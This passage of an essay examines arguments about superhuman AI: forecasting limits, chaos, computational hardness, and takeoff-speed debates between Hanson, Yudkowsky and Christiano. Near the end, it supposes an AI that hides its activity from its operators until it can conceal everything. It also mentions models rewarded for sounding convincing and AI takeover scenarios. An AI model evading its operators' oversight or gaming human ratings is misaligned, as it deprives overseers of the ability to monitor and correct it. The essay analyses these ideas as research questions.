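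Klein found that people's mental simulations can usually handle only about three causes and six steps. One professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. Less skilled experts named only two of these factors and could not simulate anything. The professor's main mistake was believing the government's promise to close unproductive factories ruthlessly. Sotala suggests that adding the government's caution as a fourth factor might have made the simulation much more accurate.

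Computer models can already handle thousands of variables, but adding variables doesn't always improve a forecast. The number of possible interactions grows quickly, from three pairs among three causes to 190 pairs among 20. A forecaster who doesn't know how most of those pairs behave may do better by leaving them out. So a machine that can run larger simulations still needs better patterns for how causes interact.

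### What superforecasters show

Sotala's main evidence that people can do much better than they usually do comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Participants gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean missile launch or Greece leaving the European Union. The project called the best of them superforecasters. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a question with two possible answers is

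$$B = 2(1-p)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.5.

According to Sotala, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.25 at the end of the first year, and the other participants had a score of 0.37. These scores are equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 65% and 57%, respectively, every time. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days before an event than the others were 100 days before. Sotala cites Barbara Mellers and colleagues for a superforecaster score of 0.07 at the end of the second year, equivalent to a probability of 81%. Brier scores depend on how hard the questions are, so the fall from 0.25 to 0.07 may not be entirely due to better forecasting. The comparison between groups in the same year is more reliable.

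Superforecasters also reportedly did about 30% better than intelligence analysts who had access to secret information. This claim deserves less weight because it comes from a newspaper columnist who quoted an unnamed participant, and the intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied it.

The best forecasters had no special knowledge of most of the subjects they made predictions about. When a superforecaster called Bill Flack was asked whether investigators would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains, he first found out whether it would still be detectable after several years. He then considered how it could have got there. Israel or a Palestinian enemy might have poisoned Arafat, or someone might have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. Flack broke each possibility into smaller questions and researched those. A machine could give each question to a separate copy and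 combine the results, without losing track of the main question.

Sotala infers that modest improvements in simulation could make forecasts much more accurate, because superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than other people. His evidence fits this, but the superforecasters may have had other advantages, such as using probabilities more carefully. Their forecasts became less accurate when rounded to the nearest 5%.

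Superforecasters are people, so their success shows only that it is possible to forecast better than ordinary people do. Team results are more relevant to whether anything could beat the best individuals. Forecasters in teams scored 0.05 to 0.10 better than individuals with similar training in the first year, and 0.02 to 0.08 better in the second. Teams gained even though their members had to read much of the same material separately and could share what they learned only by writing it down, neither of which a machine would need to do.

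A contest between AI systems and superforecasters could test this directly. Both would have to answer the same questions on the same day, and the events would have to happen after the AI systems' training ended. Otherwise the training data might include the outcomes.

### How much a machine could learn from records

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that a machine can't become an expert quickly, because gaining knowledge requires interacting with the world, which takes time. Sotala replies that records can also provide feedback. Serious chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They guess the grandmaster's next move and then look it up. A machine could study a vast number of games at once, and could similarly learn about people from recorded conversations.

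This works well for predicting what people will do, but less well for deciding how to influence them. A recording shows what happened after someone apologised, but not what would have happened if they had stayed silent. A large collection of similar conversations can help, although people who apologise may differ in other ways from people who don't. Sotala acknowledges a related problem in physics, where learning something new would probably require experiments.

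He concludes that no AI could make a single plan that covered every possibility, because prediction has real limits. An AI might still adapt to events better and faster than people can, much as a strong chess player wins without planning the whole game in advance. He thinks we can't rule out AI becoming highly capable in a short time, though he doesn't claim that it will. Progress could be very fast if getting past the human level takes only more of what produced human-level AI, such as larger simulations, and slower if it takes new ideas.

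He suggested that AI might learn from "superhumanly small amounts of data", but language models still need far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. In Bostrom's terms, they have improved more in speed and numbers than in this aspect of quality.

### Whether the method that reaches human level can go further

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more general argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His argument has three premises: there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. He added the condition that nothing, such as a war or a ban, prevents this. The third premise, unlike the second, depends on machines designing better machines.

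Chalmers supported the second premise with the idea of an extendible method, which is a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligence. He argued that

1. if there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it;
2. if an extendible method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend the method;
3. extending the method will produce AI+.

The argument depends on the first step, since the second and third follow from the definition. Not every method is extendible. Parents produce children with human-level intelligence, but they can't produce a genius by improving their technique. Imitating a human brain on a computer isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate imitation would only be more like the original. The imitation could run faster, but Chalmers doesn't count speed alone as greater intelligence. Machine learning looks more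 promising, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

Language models, which Chalmers could not have considered in 2010, are hard to classify because they use machine learning but learn by predicting what people wrote. If they only became better at imitating people, they would be more like the brain imitation, and further training would bring them closer to the human level but not past it.

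Models trained on human writing could exceed the people who wrote it in several ways. A model learns from many people, and their mistakes may cancel out. If eleven doctors each make the right diagnosis 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 92% of the time. A model that learned to give their most common answer would be more accurate than any one of them. Real doctors often make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. People also write down facts that they didn't work out themselves. To predict the next number in a table of measurements, a model may need to understand chemistry better than the technician who copied the numbers from an instrument.

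Developers can also add training that doesn't depend on imitation. They trained the Go program AlphaGo on human games and then had it play against itself. It defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, with moves that professionals called creative. This method could clearly be extended, because the rules of Go determine who wins, so AlphaGo didn't need a person to judge its moves. Developers do something similar with language models when they reward correct answers in mathematics or programs that pass their tests.

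This kind of training is harder to use when only human judgment can decide whether an answer is good. A model that people reward for good legal advice may instead learn to give advice that sounds convincing to them. But people's ratings could still teach a model to do better work than they can, because readers, for example, can recognise a better novel than any they could write. This stops working when the raters can no longer tell which of two answers is better.

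Chalmers's premise is therefore more plausible for some abilities than for others. At this point in his argument, he assumed that every system has a single level of intelligence, though he noted that someone might deny this. Without that assumption, a method could be extendible in mathematics but not in legal advice. This fits the uneven transfer that Hu and colleagues found after reward training. A machine could still surpass people at every ability, but developers might need several extendible methods to build it.

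### Where machines are ahead and behind

Shanteau's list gives a rough idea of where machines should surpass people first. Chess and Go have clear goals and immediate feedback, and programs now beat the best human players at both. Software can often check answers in mathematics and programming. Judging a defendant or managing an office provides less feedback, and it may take years to arrive.

The results for general-purpose systems only partly fit this pattern. In the ten-ability profile, GPT-5 did as well at reading and writing, where correct answers are harder to define, as it did at mathematics. Its failure to store long-term memories also has little to do with feedback, and is evidence of a missing part rather than a limit on what machines can learn.

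Machines now match ordinary people at a growing range of abilities, as the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores show. But these tests can't show how fast the range of superhuman abilities is growing, because they measure machines against a level that people have already reached. Measuring that growth would require tasks on which even experts fall well short of a perfect score, and experts would need to attempt the same tasks with their usual tools.

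## Arguments that little lies above the human level

Even if engineers can build faster and larger minds, they might not get far ahead of us. Some people argue that human thought is already universal, so a machine could never understand anything that people can't. Others argue that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, because much of the world is too unpredictable, or its problems too hard, for better thinking to help. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a machine might have thoughts that no person could have and still be unable to forecast the weather two months ahead.

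### Whether people can already understand everything

A computer is universal if it can do whatever any other computer can do, given enough time and memory. For example, a phone can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the console could imitate the phone with enough memory and time. A universal computer needs only a few simple operations, such as copying a digit or checking whether two digits match, because a program can combine these to do everything else. A patient person with a pencil and plenty of paper can carry out these operations too.

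The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that understanding is universal in much the same way. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people "universal explainers". According to a review on the website Fourmilab, this means that people can in principle explain everything, either by continuing to guess and criticise or by building tools that help. Deutsch (2019) applies the idea to AGI in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He argues that all thinking is computation, so a person could have any thought that an AGI could have, and the two would differ only in speed and memory. He thinks technology can equalise both, so he rejects the worry that people would be to AGIs as insects are to people.

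Deutsch also thinks that prehistoric people were mentally capable of progress, but that their cultures suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that almost nobody invented anything for hundreds of thousands of years. If he is right, their brains were as capable as those of modern physicists, and they differed only in what they had learned.

Another argument for human universality is that biologists can usually work out what an animal is doing and why it succeeds, while no animal can do the same for people. This would be easy to explain if people could model anything. If each species had only its own specialised kinds of intelligence, we might expect octopuses, for example, to keep succeeding by methods that made no sense to us.

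But people could be able to understand animals simply because they are more intelligent than them. A teenager can follow a six-year-old's reasoning, but that doesn't show that teenagers are as intelligent as possible. Chess programs are a harder test than animals. Good players know a program's goal and the rules it follows, but they can't predict all its moves, or they would play as well as it does. Some people who use the argument from animals don't share Deutsch's conclusion. They think that people have a general method of thinking but little computing power to run it on, so a machine with the same method and more power could go far beyond them.

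### The cost of understanding

The argument from universality is weak mainly because it leaves out how long a computation would take. A person could do by hand the billions of sums that a language model needs to produce one word, but at one a second, without sleep, the first billion would take 32 years. Doing the sums also wouldn't make the person understand the result. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on gwern.net, makes this point with an ant that has billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. The ant could perhaps work through everything about human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

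Differences in speed and memory can therefore determine what anyone ever understands. If a machine thinks a million times faster than a person and finds an explanation in a day, the person would need 2,700 years to find it. If a theory of the cell required a million short notes, a person reading one every five seconds would need 58 days without a break to read them all. By then the person would have forgotten most of them, whereas a mind with a larger memory could compare them directly.

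Deutsch answers that the technology that speeds up machines will also speed up human thought, as writing and tallying already have. This may be true, but it gives no reason to think that little lies above the present human level. Someone whose implant made them think a million times faster would be a speed superintelligence. The Fourmilab review includes "our own intellectually transcendent descendents" among the tools that might help people explain everything. If people can understand everything only by building minds better than their own, superintelligence must be possible. Whether people could keep up with machines is a separate question. They would be at a disadvantage, because a developer can move a program to a faster computer, but nobody knows how to do that with a brain.

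Some ideas might also be beyond us no matter how much time we had. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that thing. A rat is presumably closed to the idea of an electron, and McGinn suspects that people are closed to whatever explains how brains produce consciousness. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, suggests how this could happen. An engineer can wipe a computer's memory and load any program, but nobody can do that to a brain, so inborn rules of grammar or categories of perception might permanently limit human thought. Machines are finite too, though their limits may be less restrictive.

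Cognitive closure is difficult to test. Nobody can give an example of an idea that people can't grasp, and an unsolved problem may be hard rather than beyond us. People can also reason far beyond what they perceive. Mathematicians prove theorems about spaces with a hundred dimensions, which none of them can picture. The argument from cost is stronger because it doesn't assume that any thoughts are impossible for us.

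### Why better measurements extend forecasts so little

Sotala summarises an argument, made earlier by Anderson and Lawrence, that the world's unpredictability limits intelligence. To predict slightly further ahead, a mind must consider vastly more possibilities, so beyond some point extra intelligence brings little benefit. The usual example is weather forecasting.

Weather is chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. Suppose the initial error is $\delta_0$, the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches $\Delta$, and errors double every $d$ days. After $T$ days the error has doubled $T/d$ times, so it is $\delta_0 \times 2^{T/d}$. Setting this equal to $\Delta$ gives the useful length of the forecast:

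$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}\right)$$

A doubling time of two days is realistic, since *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports 1.5 to 2.3 days for several AI weather models. Measurements 1,000 times more precise would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, or about ten doublings, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Extending it by another 20 days would require measurements a million times more precise than today's.

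The atmosphere is even harder to predict than this. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula holds only while errors are tiny. Turbulent air contains swirls of many sizes, and errors grow fastest in the smallest. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in some such fluids, any error, however small, would ruin the forecast within a fixed time.

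The standard theory of turbulence shows how that could happen. In this theory, a swirl half as large as another takes about 63% as long to turn over. If an error takes five days to spread to a whole weather system from swirls half its size, it would take 3.15 days to reach those swirls from ones half their size, and 1.98 days for the step before that. The total never exceeds 5 / (1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days, however many steps we add. Perfectly measuring the swirls in the first four steps would give 11.4 of those days, and measuring all the smaller ones would add only about two.

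Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit of useful weather forecasts at about two weeks. After that, according to *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024), forecasts are no better than simple ones such as the average for the time of year. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues, who found that making today's errors in the starting conditions ten times smaller would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

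Vonich and Hakim think that much longer forecasts are possible. They searched for small changes to the starting data that would make GraphCast, an AI weather model, reproduce the weather of 2020. These changes reduced the error at ten days by 86%, and the longest forecasts met a common standard of usefulness for 27 days. But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the researchers used the later weather to choose the changes, as they acknowledge. When they used the same starting data in another model, the error fell by only 21%, so the changes probably made up for some of GraphCast's faults.

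### When a proven limit applies only to one method

AI weather models also show that not every claimed limit can be trusted. By one earlier estimate, forecasting the weather from past data alone would require $10^{30}$ years of records. Models now trained on about 40 years of records beat the best physics-based models on many measures, using a tiny fraction of the computation. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the old estimate assumed a forecaster who looks for a past day that closely resembles today. Neural networks instead learn general rules for how the weather changes, and can apply what they learn in one region to another.

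Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that these models forecast better when they leave out fast, small-scale changes. Leaving these out avoids the rapid growth of errors that starts at small scales. A version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward one day at a time is useful for 9.3 days, while one that moves forward an hour at a time is useful for only two. This has not extended ordinary forecasts beyond two weeks. It is also a reason to be careful with Vonich and Hakim's result, since a model in which errors grow too slowly may make the real atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

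### Acting without a long forecast

AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* describes a simpler chaotic system. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 hits the uncertainty has grown 244 million times, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disk. Nobody can launch a ball precisely enough to avoid this. Heninger and Johnson (2023) introduce the same research in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* and conclude that some abilities have ceilings that no intelligence could pass. They suspect that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

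But a pinball player can watch the ball and use the flippers when it comes near, so she doesn't have to predict 12 hits. A reader commenting on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that the better someone can control what happens, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts. Likewise, a manipulator can listen to his victim and adjust his story without having to know what the victim will say next week.

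Planners can also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. A farmer who can't predict when it will rain can install irrigation. An insurer can't tell which houses will burn down but can estimate how many will. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, but add that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

### What computational hardness rules out

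Some problems are hard even when nothing about them is uncertain. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, considers the theory of such problems a more reliable basis than talk of intelligence for judging what AI can do. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the task is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. There are 181,440 possible routes for ten cities and about 60 million billion for 20.

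Clever methods avoid checking every route, but in the worst cases the work required by the known exact methods still grows exponentially with the number of cities. If each extra city doubles the work, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more cities. Weather forecasting similarly gains little from faster computers. The route problem is NP-hard. If the conjecture that P ≠ NP is true, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case exactly without the work eventually growing faster than any fixed power of the number of cities. This limit would apply to a superintelligence too.

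However, the theorem would apply only to a method that must give an exact answer in every case. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that people have found the shortest route through one list of 85,900 cities. They have also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says the same limit plausibly applies to brains. He adds that to defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect methods that are better than ours.

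People can often avoid a hard problem altogether. A spy who can't break a code can steal the key, and the essay lists many similar things that America's National Security Agency has done. A warehouse owner whose robots navigate badly can stick barcodes on the floor.

*10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. A reader of *Complexity No Bar to AI* replied that the theory is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially when theorists study average cases and approximate answers. The reader's examples of problems that are hard in practice include simulating quantum mechanics.

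### Why experiments take time

Thinking can't settle a question if the existing evidence fits several answers. Suppose that one of 1,000 soil samples contains a useful bacterium, and a culture takes a month to show whether it is there. Someone who tests one sample at a time will need about 500 months on average, or nearly 42 years. A better planner numbers the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and starts ten cultures at once. The first contains a little of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second contains every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. After a month, the results give the number of the right sample, with a 1 for each positive culture and a 0 for each negative one.

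Better planning has cut the wait from 42 years to one month, but no amount of intelligence can make the bacteria grow faster. It also can't reduce the number of cultures to nine, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 samples. A superintelligence would often need far fewer experiments than people do, but it would still have to wait for the results. Sometimes it wouldn't need a new experiment, because people would already have collected the evidence without working out what it implied.

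### How far people are from the ceiling

Sotala replies to all these arguments that limits to prediction don't imply that people are anywhere near those limits. Heninger and Johnson write that there can be little room to improve on people when a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that nothing could do it well. Many tasks fall between these extremes.

| Task | What people achieve | What machines achieve | Room above people |
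|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Perfect play | Perfect play | None |
| Chess | A peak rating of about 2882 (Magnus Carlsen) | A rating of about 3358 (the program Komodo, 2016) | At least 476 points |
| Forecasting the weather | Very little without computers | Useful forecasts for about 9 days | Large without computers, but perhaps only another week or so beyond today's models |
| Finding a protein's shape from its chemical sequence | Slow laboratory work | Predictions for about 200 million proteins | Very large |

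How much better than humans a superintelligence could be at forecasting the weather depends on what we mean by the human level. It could improve much less on the forecasts of meteorologists, who already rely on computers, than on those of someone looking at the sky.

Protein structure prediction shows how badly people can misjudge the limits of what is possible. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and the technology writer Ramez Naam once used predicting that shape as an example of a problem whose difficulty can grow exponentially. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted the shapes of natural proteins well enough for the company to release predictions for about 200 million of them. The worst cases may still be intractable, but most natural proteins are probably not among them, because they fold by themselves inside cells. The structures that scientists had already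 measured also contained enough information to predict many others. Knowing a protein's shape still doesn't show whether a drug that attaches to it will help patients.

### What small advantages add up to

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* argues that where people are already close to a ceiling, the small distance that remains usually doesn't matter. For people who profit from predictions by something like betting, as insurers do, the essay finds that each further gain in accuracy is worth much less than the one before. Improving from 90% to 99%, for example, prevents nine mistakes in every 100 predictions, while improving from 99% to 99.9% prevents less than one. The essay suggests that if every field needs a separate improvement, as the ensemble hypothesis implies, strongly superhuman intelligence might never be worth the cost.

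This reasoning fails when one mistake can ruin a long project. If a project has 100 steps and each must succeed, someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it 37% of the time. At 99.9%, they will finish it 90% of the time, so preventing less than one mistake per 100 steps more than doubles the chance of success.

Advantages in different fields can also multiply. A company that is 10% better than its competitors at ten things will produce 10% more if its output is the sum of the ten, but 2.6 times as much if its output is their product. Real companies are somewhere in between. *Complexity no Bar to AI* suggests that scientists' output may similarly depend on motivation times intelligence times creativity. Small advantages also build up over time. An investor who earns 6% a year instead of 5% will have 60% more money after 50 years.

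Rivalry can make a small advantage decisive, because the reward may depend on who is ahead and not on how far, as in a horse race won by a fraction of a second. By the standard rating formula, the chess engine Komodo in 2016 would have scored 94% against Carlsen at his best. If we treat every game as a win or a loss, it would have won 99.8% of five-game matches. A small advantage can be decisive even when chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. A forecast that reaches one day further helps a farmer a little, but a trader who has it first might take most of the profit from a change in crop prices.

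*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* goes further and argues that chaos wouldn't prevent a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity and taking over. That is probably true of chaos alone, since it limits people too. But better thinking decides a contest only when the two sides are otherwise fairly equal. Magnus Carlsen would easily beat the chess engine Komodo if Komodo had to start without its queen, and a machine with little money and no access to factories would also start at a disadvantage.

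People could also use machines of their own. AI Impacts points out that if people were close to the ceiling on many skills, perhaps with the help of narrow AI, they might not be at much of a disadvantage. The trader's rivals could buy the same forecast. But people who rely on a tool may not be able to tell when it is wrong. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by 2018 people who teamed up with game-playing programs no longer did better than the programs alone, so their best option was to follow the programs' advice.

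## Whether capability could jump when a missing part is supplied

If a small lead can decide a contest, it matters whether machines would pass people slowly, with rivals close behind, or pull far ahead before anyone had adjusted. They might pull ahead suddenly if AI systems were good at most of what thinking requires but lacked one important part, and somebody then supplied it. A good idea from a human team would be enough, without the systems having to redesign themselves.

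### From the structure of intelligence to the speed of progress

Suppose a machine has to improve at 50 kinds of work before it is better than people at nearly everything, and researchers make one useful discovery a month. If the ensemble hypothesis is right and each discovery helps with only one kind of work, this takes more than four years, and anyone can see the gradual progress. If the compact hypothesis is right, one discovery about the shared method might improve the machine's performance at all 50 in the same month.

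*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* expects diminishing returns under the ensemble hypothesis. These would slow progress further by leading investors to spend less on researchers and computers. As the essay notes, this reasoning fails where the winner takes most of the reward. Companies have spent enormous sums on AI, which fits the compact hypothesis and a race for first place equally well.

There are two exceptions to this link between structure and speed. The first is that an ensemble's capability can jump when its last necessary part is supplied. If a job needs ten abilities, and a machine gets nine of them right 95% of the time each but the tenth only 10% of the time, it will finish the job about 6% of the time. Raising the tenth ability to 95% lifts that to 60%. Engineers may have spent years improving the other nine with little to show for it, because the weak tenth ability kept the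 completion rate low.

A compact method can also improve without jumping. Suppose a single learning method does everything, and its errors fall by a tenth each time its computing power doubles. If that happens every six months, errors fall by 19% a year in every field at once. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, modelled AI progress this way, with capability rising continuously as developers use more computing power and find better algorithms. Continuous progress can still be quick. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains that he asked how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of jobs to AI that could do all of them. But his framework isn't evidence that progress is continuous, because it assumes so from the start.

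A forecaster therefore needs to know which hypothesis is true, how much capability is held back by the lack of the missing part, and whether the first version of that part will work well or be crude.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether AI capability could jump suddenly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", which he called FOOM. It would take weeks or hours and happen inside one project while the rest of the world stayed roughly where it was. He based most of his case on machines that improve themselves, but he also thought that a few insights into the architecture of a mind could be worth more than any amount of accumulated knowledge.

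*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a later passage in which Hanson described the scenario he doubted. In it, a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in the architecture of its AI and applies it. Hanson thought that such innovations contribute little to progress, and that future minds would get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". He expected many companies to supply the specialised pieces and trade them with one another, so no single team could get far ahead. He attributed the human advantage over chimpanzees to culture, and thought that gain could come only once.

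Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view that AI capability can rise rapidly. The Go program had a simpler design than its predecessors and learned nothing from human games, yet it became stronger than they were. After three days of playing against itself, it was better than any person. It did this without centuries of human Go knowledge, although the need for that sort of accumulated content was supposed to prevent rapid gains. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far out of human reach, without self-improvement.

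Hanson replied that programmers have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data. Real software combines many such tools, and most of the work lies in managing the complexity that results. He therefore saw one more good tool as weak evidence that a few tools would be enough for the whole economy. This was a fair reply about Go, where the program could generate unlimited practice and the rules decided who had won. It was harder to defend after language models arrived. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo observed that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which beat more specialised programs using a simple, off-the-shelf design and a lot of computing power.

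*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* revisited the debate about 15 years after it began and scored the predictions that later events could test. Hanson had thought well of Cyc, a project to type millions of facts about the world into a database by hand, while Yudkowsky correctly gave it almost no chance. But Yudkowsky also expected AI projects to have such different designs that an improvement to one would rarely help another. Most of the field has since settled on transformers, so an improvement to one project often helps the others. He also expected algorithms to matter far more than computing power, and guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. The computing power used to train AI systems doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, a roughly 65,000-fold rise, and the essay attributes most of the progress to this growth.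 It concludes that Hanson did a little better overall.

For the question of a jump, I would go by those last two predictions more than by the overall score.

Language models have a simple learning method, as Yudkowsky expected, but they need enormous amounts of text and computing power, as Hanson expected. Anyone who wants to overtake the leaders has to buy the computers, and useful ideas spread quickly between companies with similar designs. One small team is therefore less likely to take a sudden lead, even if the method is simple.

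### The argument that a slightly worse version comes first

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano argues that it is usually easier to work out how to do something slightly worse than to do it properly, so he expects somebody to build the slightly worse version first. Financial incentives also favor gradual progress. If it is worth raising a sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it. These arguments don't depend on intelligence being an ensemble.

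His test for a slow takeoff is whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, before growth reached 100%.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky objected that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights would not necessarily have 95% of the ability. He gave the example of AlphaGo, which added only a few ideas to existing technology yet broke the trend in Go. He also cited the first nuclear reactor and Bitcoin, noting that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

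The pile in that court was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but the small remaining difference had an enormous effect. A population of 1,000 neutrons will have died out after 10,000 generations if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, but will have grown to about 22 million if each produces 1.001.

The reactor is a good example of a threshold, but its chain reaction feeds on its own output. That makes it more like an AI that improves itself than one that gains a missing part, so it gives little reason to expect a jump without such feedback.

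Yudkowsky's point about the surroundings also applies to an AI watched by its operators. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity from them would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. If it became able to hide everything, it might act, so a slight rise in ability could completely change its behaviour. Yudkowsky also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep early AI from adding much to economic output, so the economy could grow at its ordinary rate until very shortly before a catastrophe. If so, the absence of a four-year doubling in output would not show that a catastrophe was far off.

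Christiano responded to the Go example by arguing that few people had put much effort into computer Go before DeepMind assigned a large team to it, and that neglected problems are easier to improve quickly. He guessed that progress in Go would look fairly regular if someone plotted playing strength against research spending, though he said he didn't know the history in detail. He expected that by the time AI is close to transforming the world, companies would be competing hard and spending heavily on everything that seemed to matter. On this view, a jump is most likely to come from a part whose importance almost nobody has noticed.

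### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts (2015) began collecting cases of sudden technological progress to see how common they are. The researchers took a measure such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic, extended its past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate a new record represented. If a record that had been rising by one mile an hour every decade suddenly rose by 20 miles an hour, the jump would count as a 200-year discontinuity.

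*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 or 38 trends (the post gives both numbers). Ten events clearly advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. Another 53 caused smaller jumps, or jumps that were uncertain because the earlier trend was unclear. At least one of the large, clear jumps occurred in 32% of the trends. But the researchers chose trends partly because people had suggested them as likely to contain jumps, so Grace treats 32% as an upper limit for technology in general. She also warns that much of the data is unreliable.

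The average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any year, or about 3% over 30 years. That figure is hard to apply to AI because it is too high for an ordinary trend, given how the cases were selected. It may also be too low for a modern trend, since it covers ancient and medieval history and most of the jumps came after 1800.

Before 1919, ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but the missing part was range, as none could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so without stopping. When one could, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liners, so years of progress in speed showed up in the record all at once. Anyone who followed both range and speed could have seen the jump coming.

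Nuclear weapons depended on new physics as well as a threshold. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. This is the best historical precedent for a single discovery producing a large jump in capability, but Grace notes that new forms of energy are rare.

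Other jumps mattered less than their size suggests. *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress* puts the first transatlantic telegraph 2,085 years ahead of the trend for sending a short message. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, and it worked for only about a month. Trends in features of particular products, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. General ability is closer to overall performance than to a single feature, which is a modest reason to expect fewer jumps in it. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps, but the study did not include Go.

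### When an all-or-nothing score creates a jump

For a while, language models also seemed to show jumps in capability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' results. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly do multi-digit arithmetic, but the largest could do some.

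Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. For example, a sum with one wrong digit got no credit. When nearly right answers got partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size.

A task with 20 steps has the same effect if one mistake ruins it, because the chance of finishing is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the 20th power.

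| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If errors per step halve every year, a model takes a little over three years to go from 90% to 99% accuracy per step. In that time, a company that pays only for finished tasks will see a useless product become useful, while a researcher who counts correct steps will see steady progress. The jump in usefulness is real, but it is not evidence that the model suddenly gained a new part.

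Schaeffer and his co-authors' explanation doesn't cover every case, and finding a smooth measure afterwards is easier than knowing beforehand which one to watch. But their result showed that a sudden rise in a test score isn't enough to establish a jump in capability. The jump also has to appear when the test is scored differently.

### What recent measurements show

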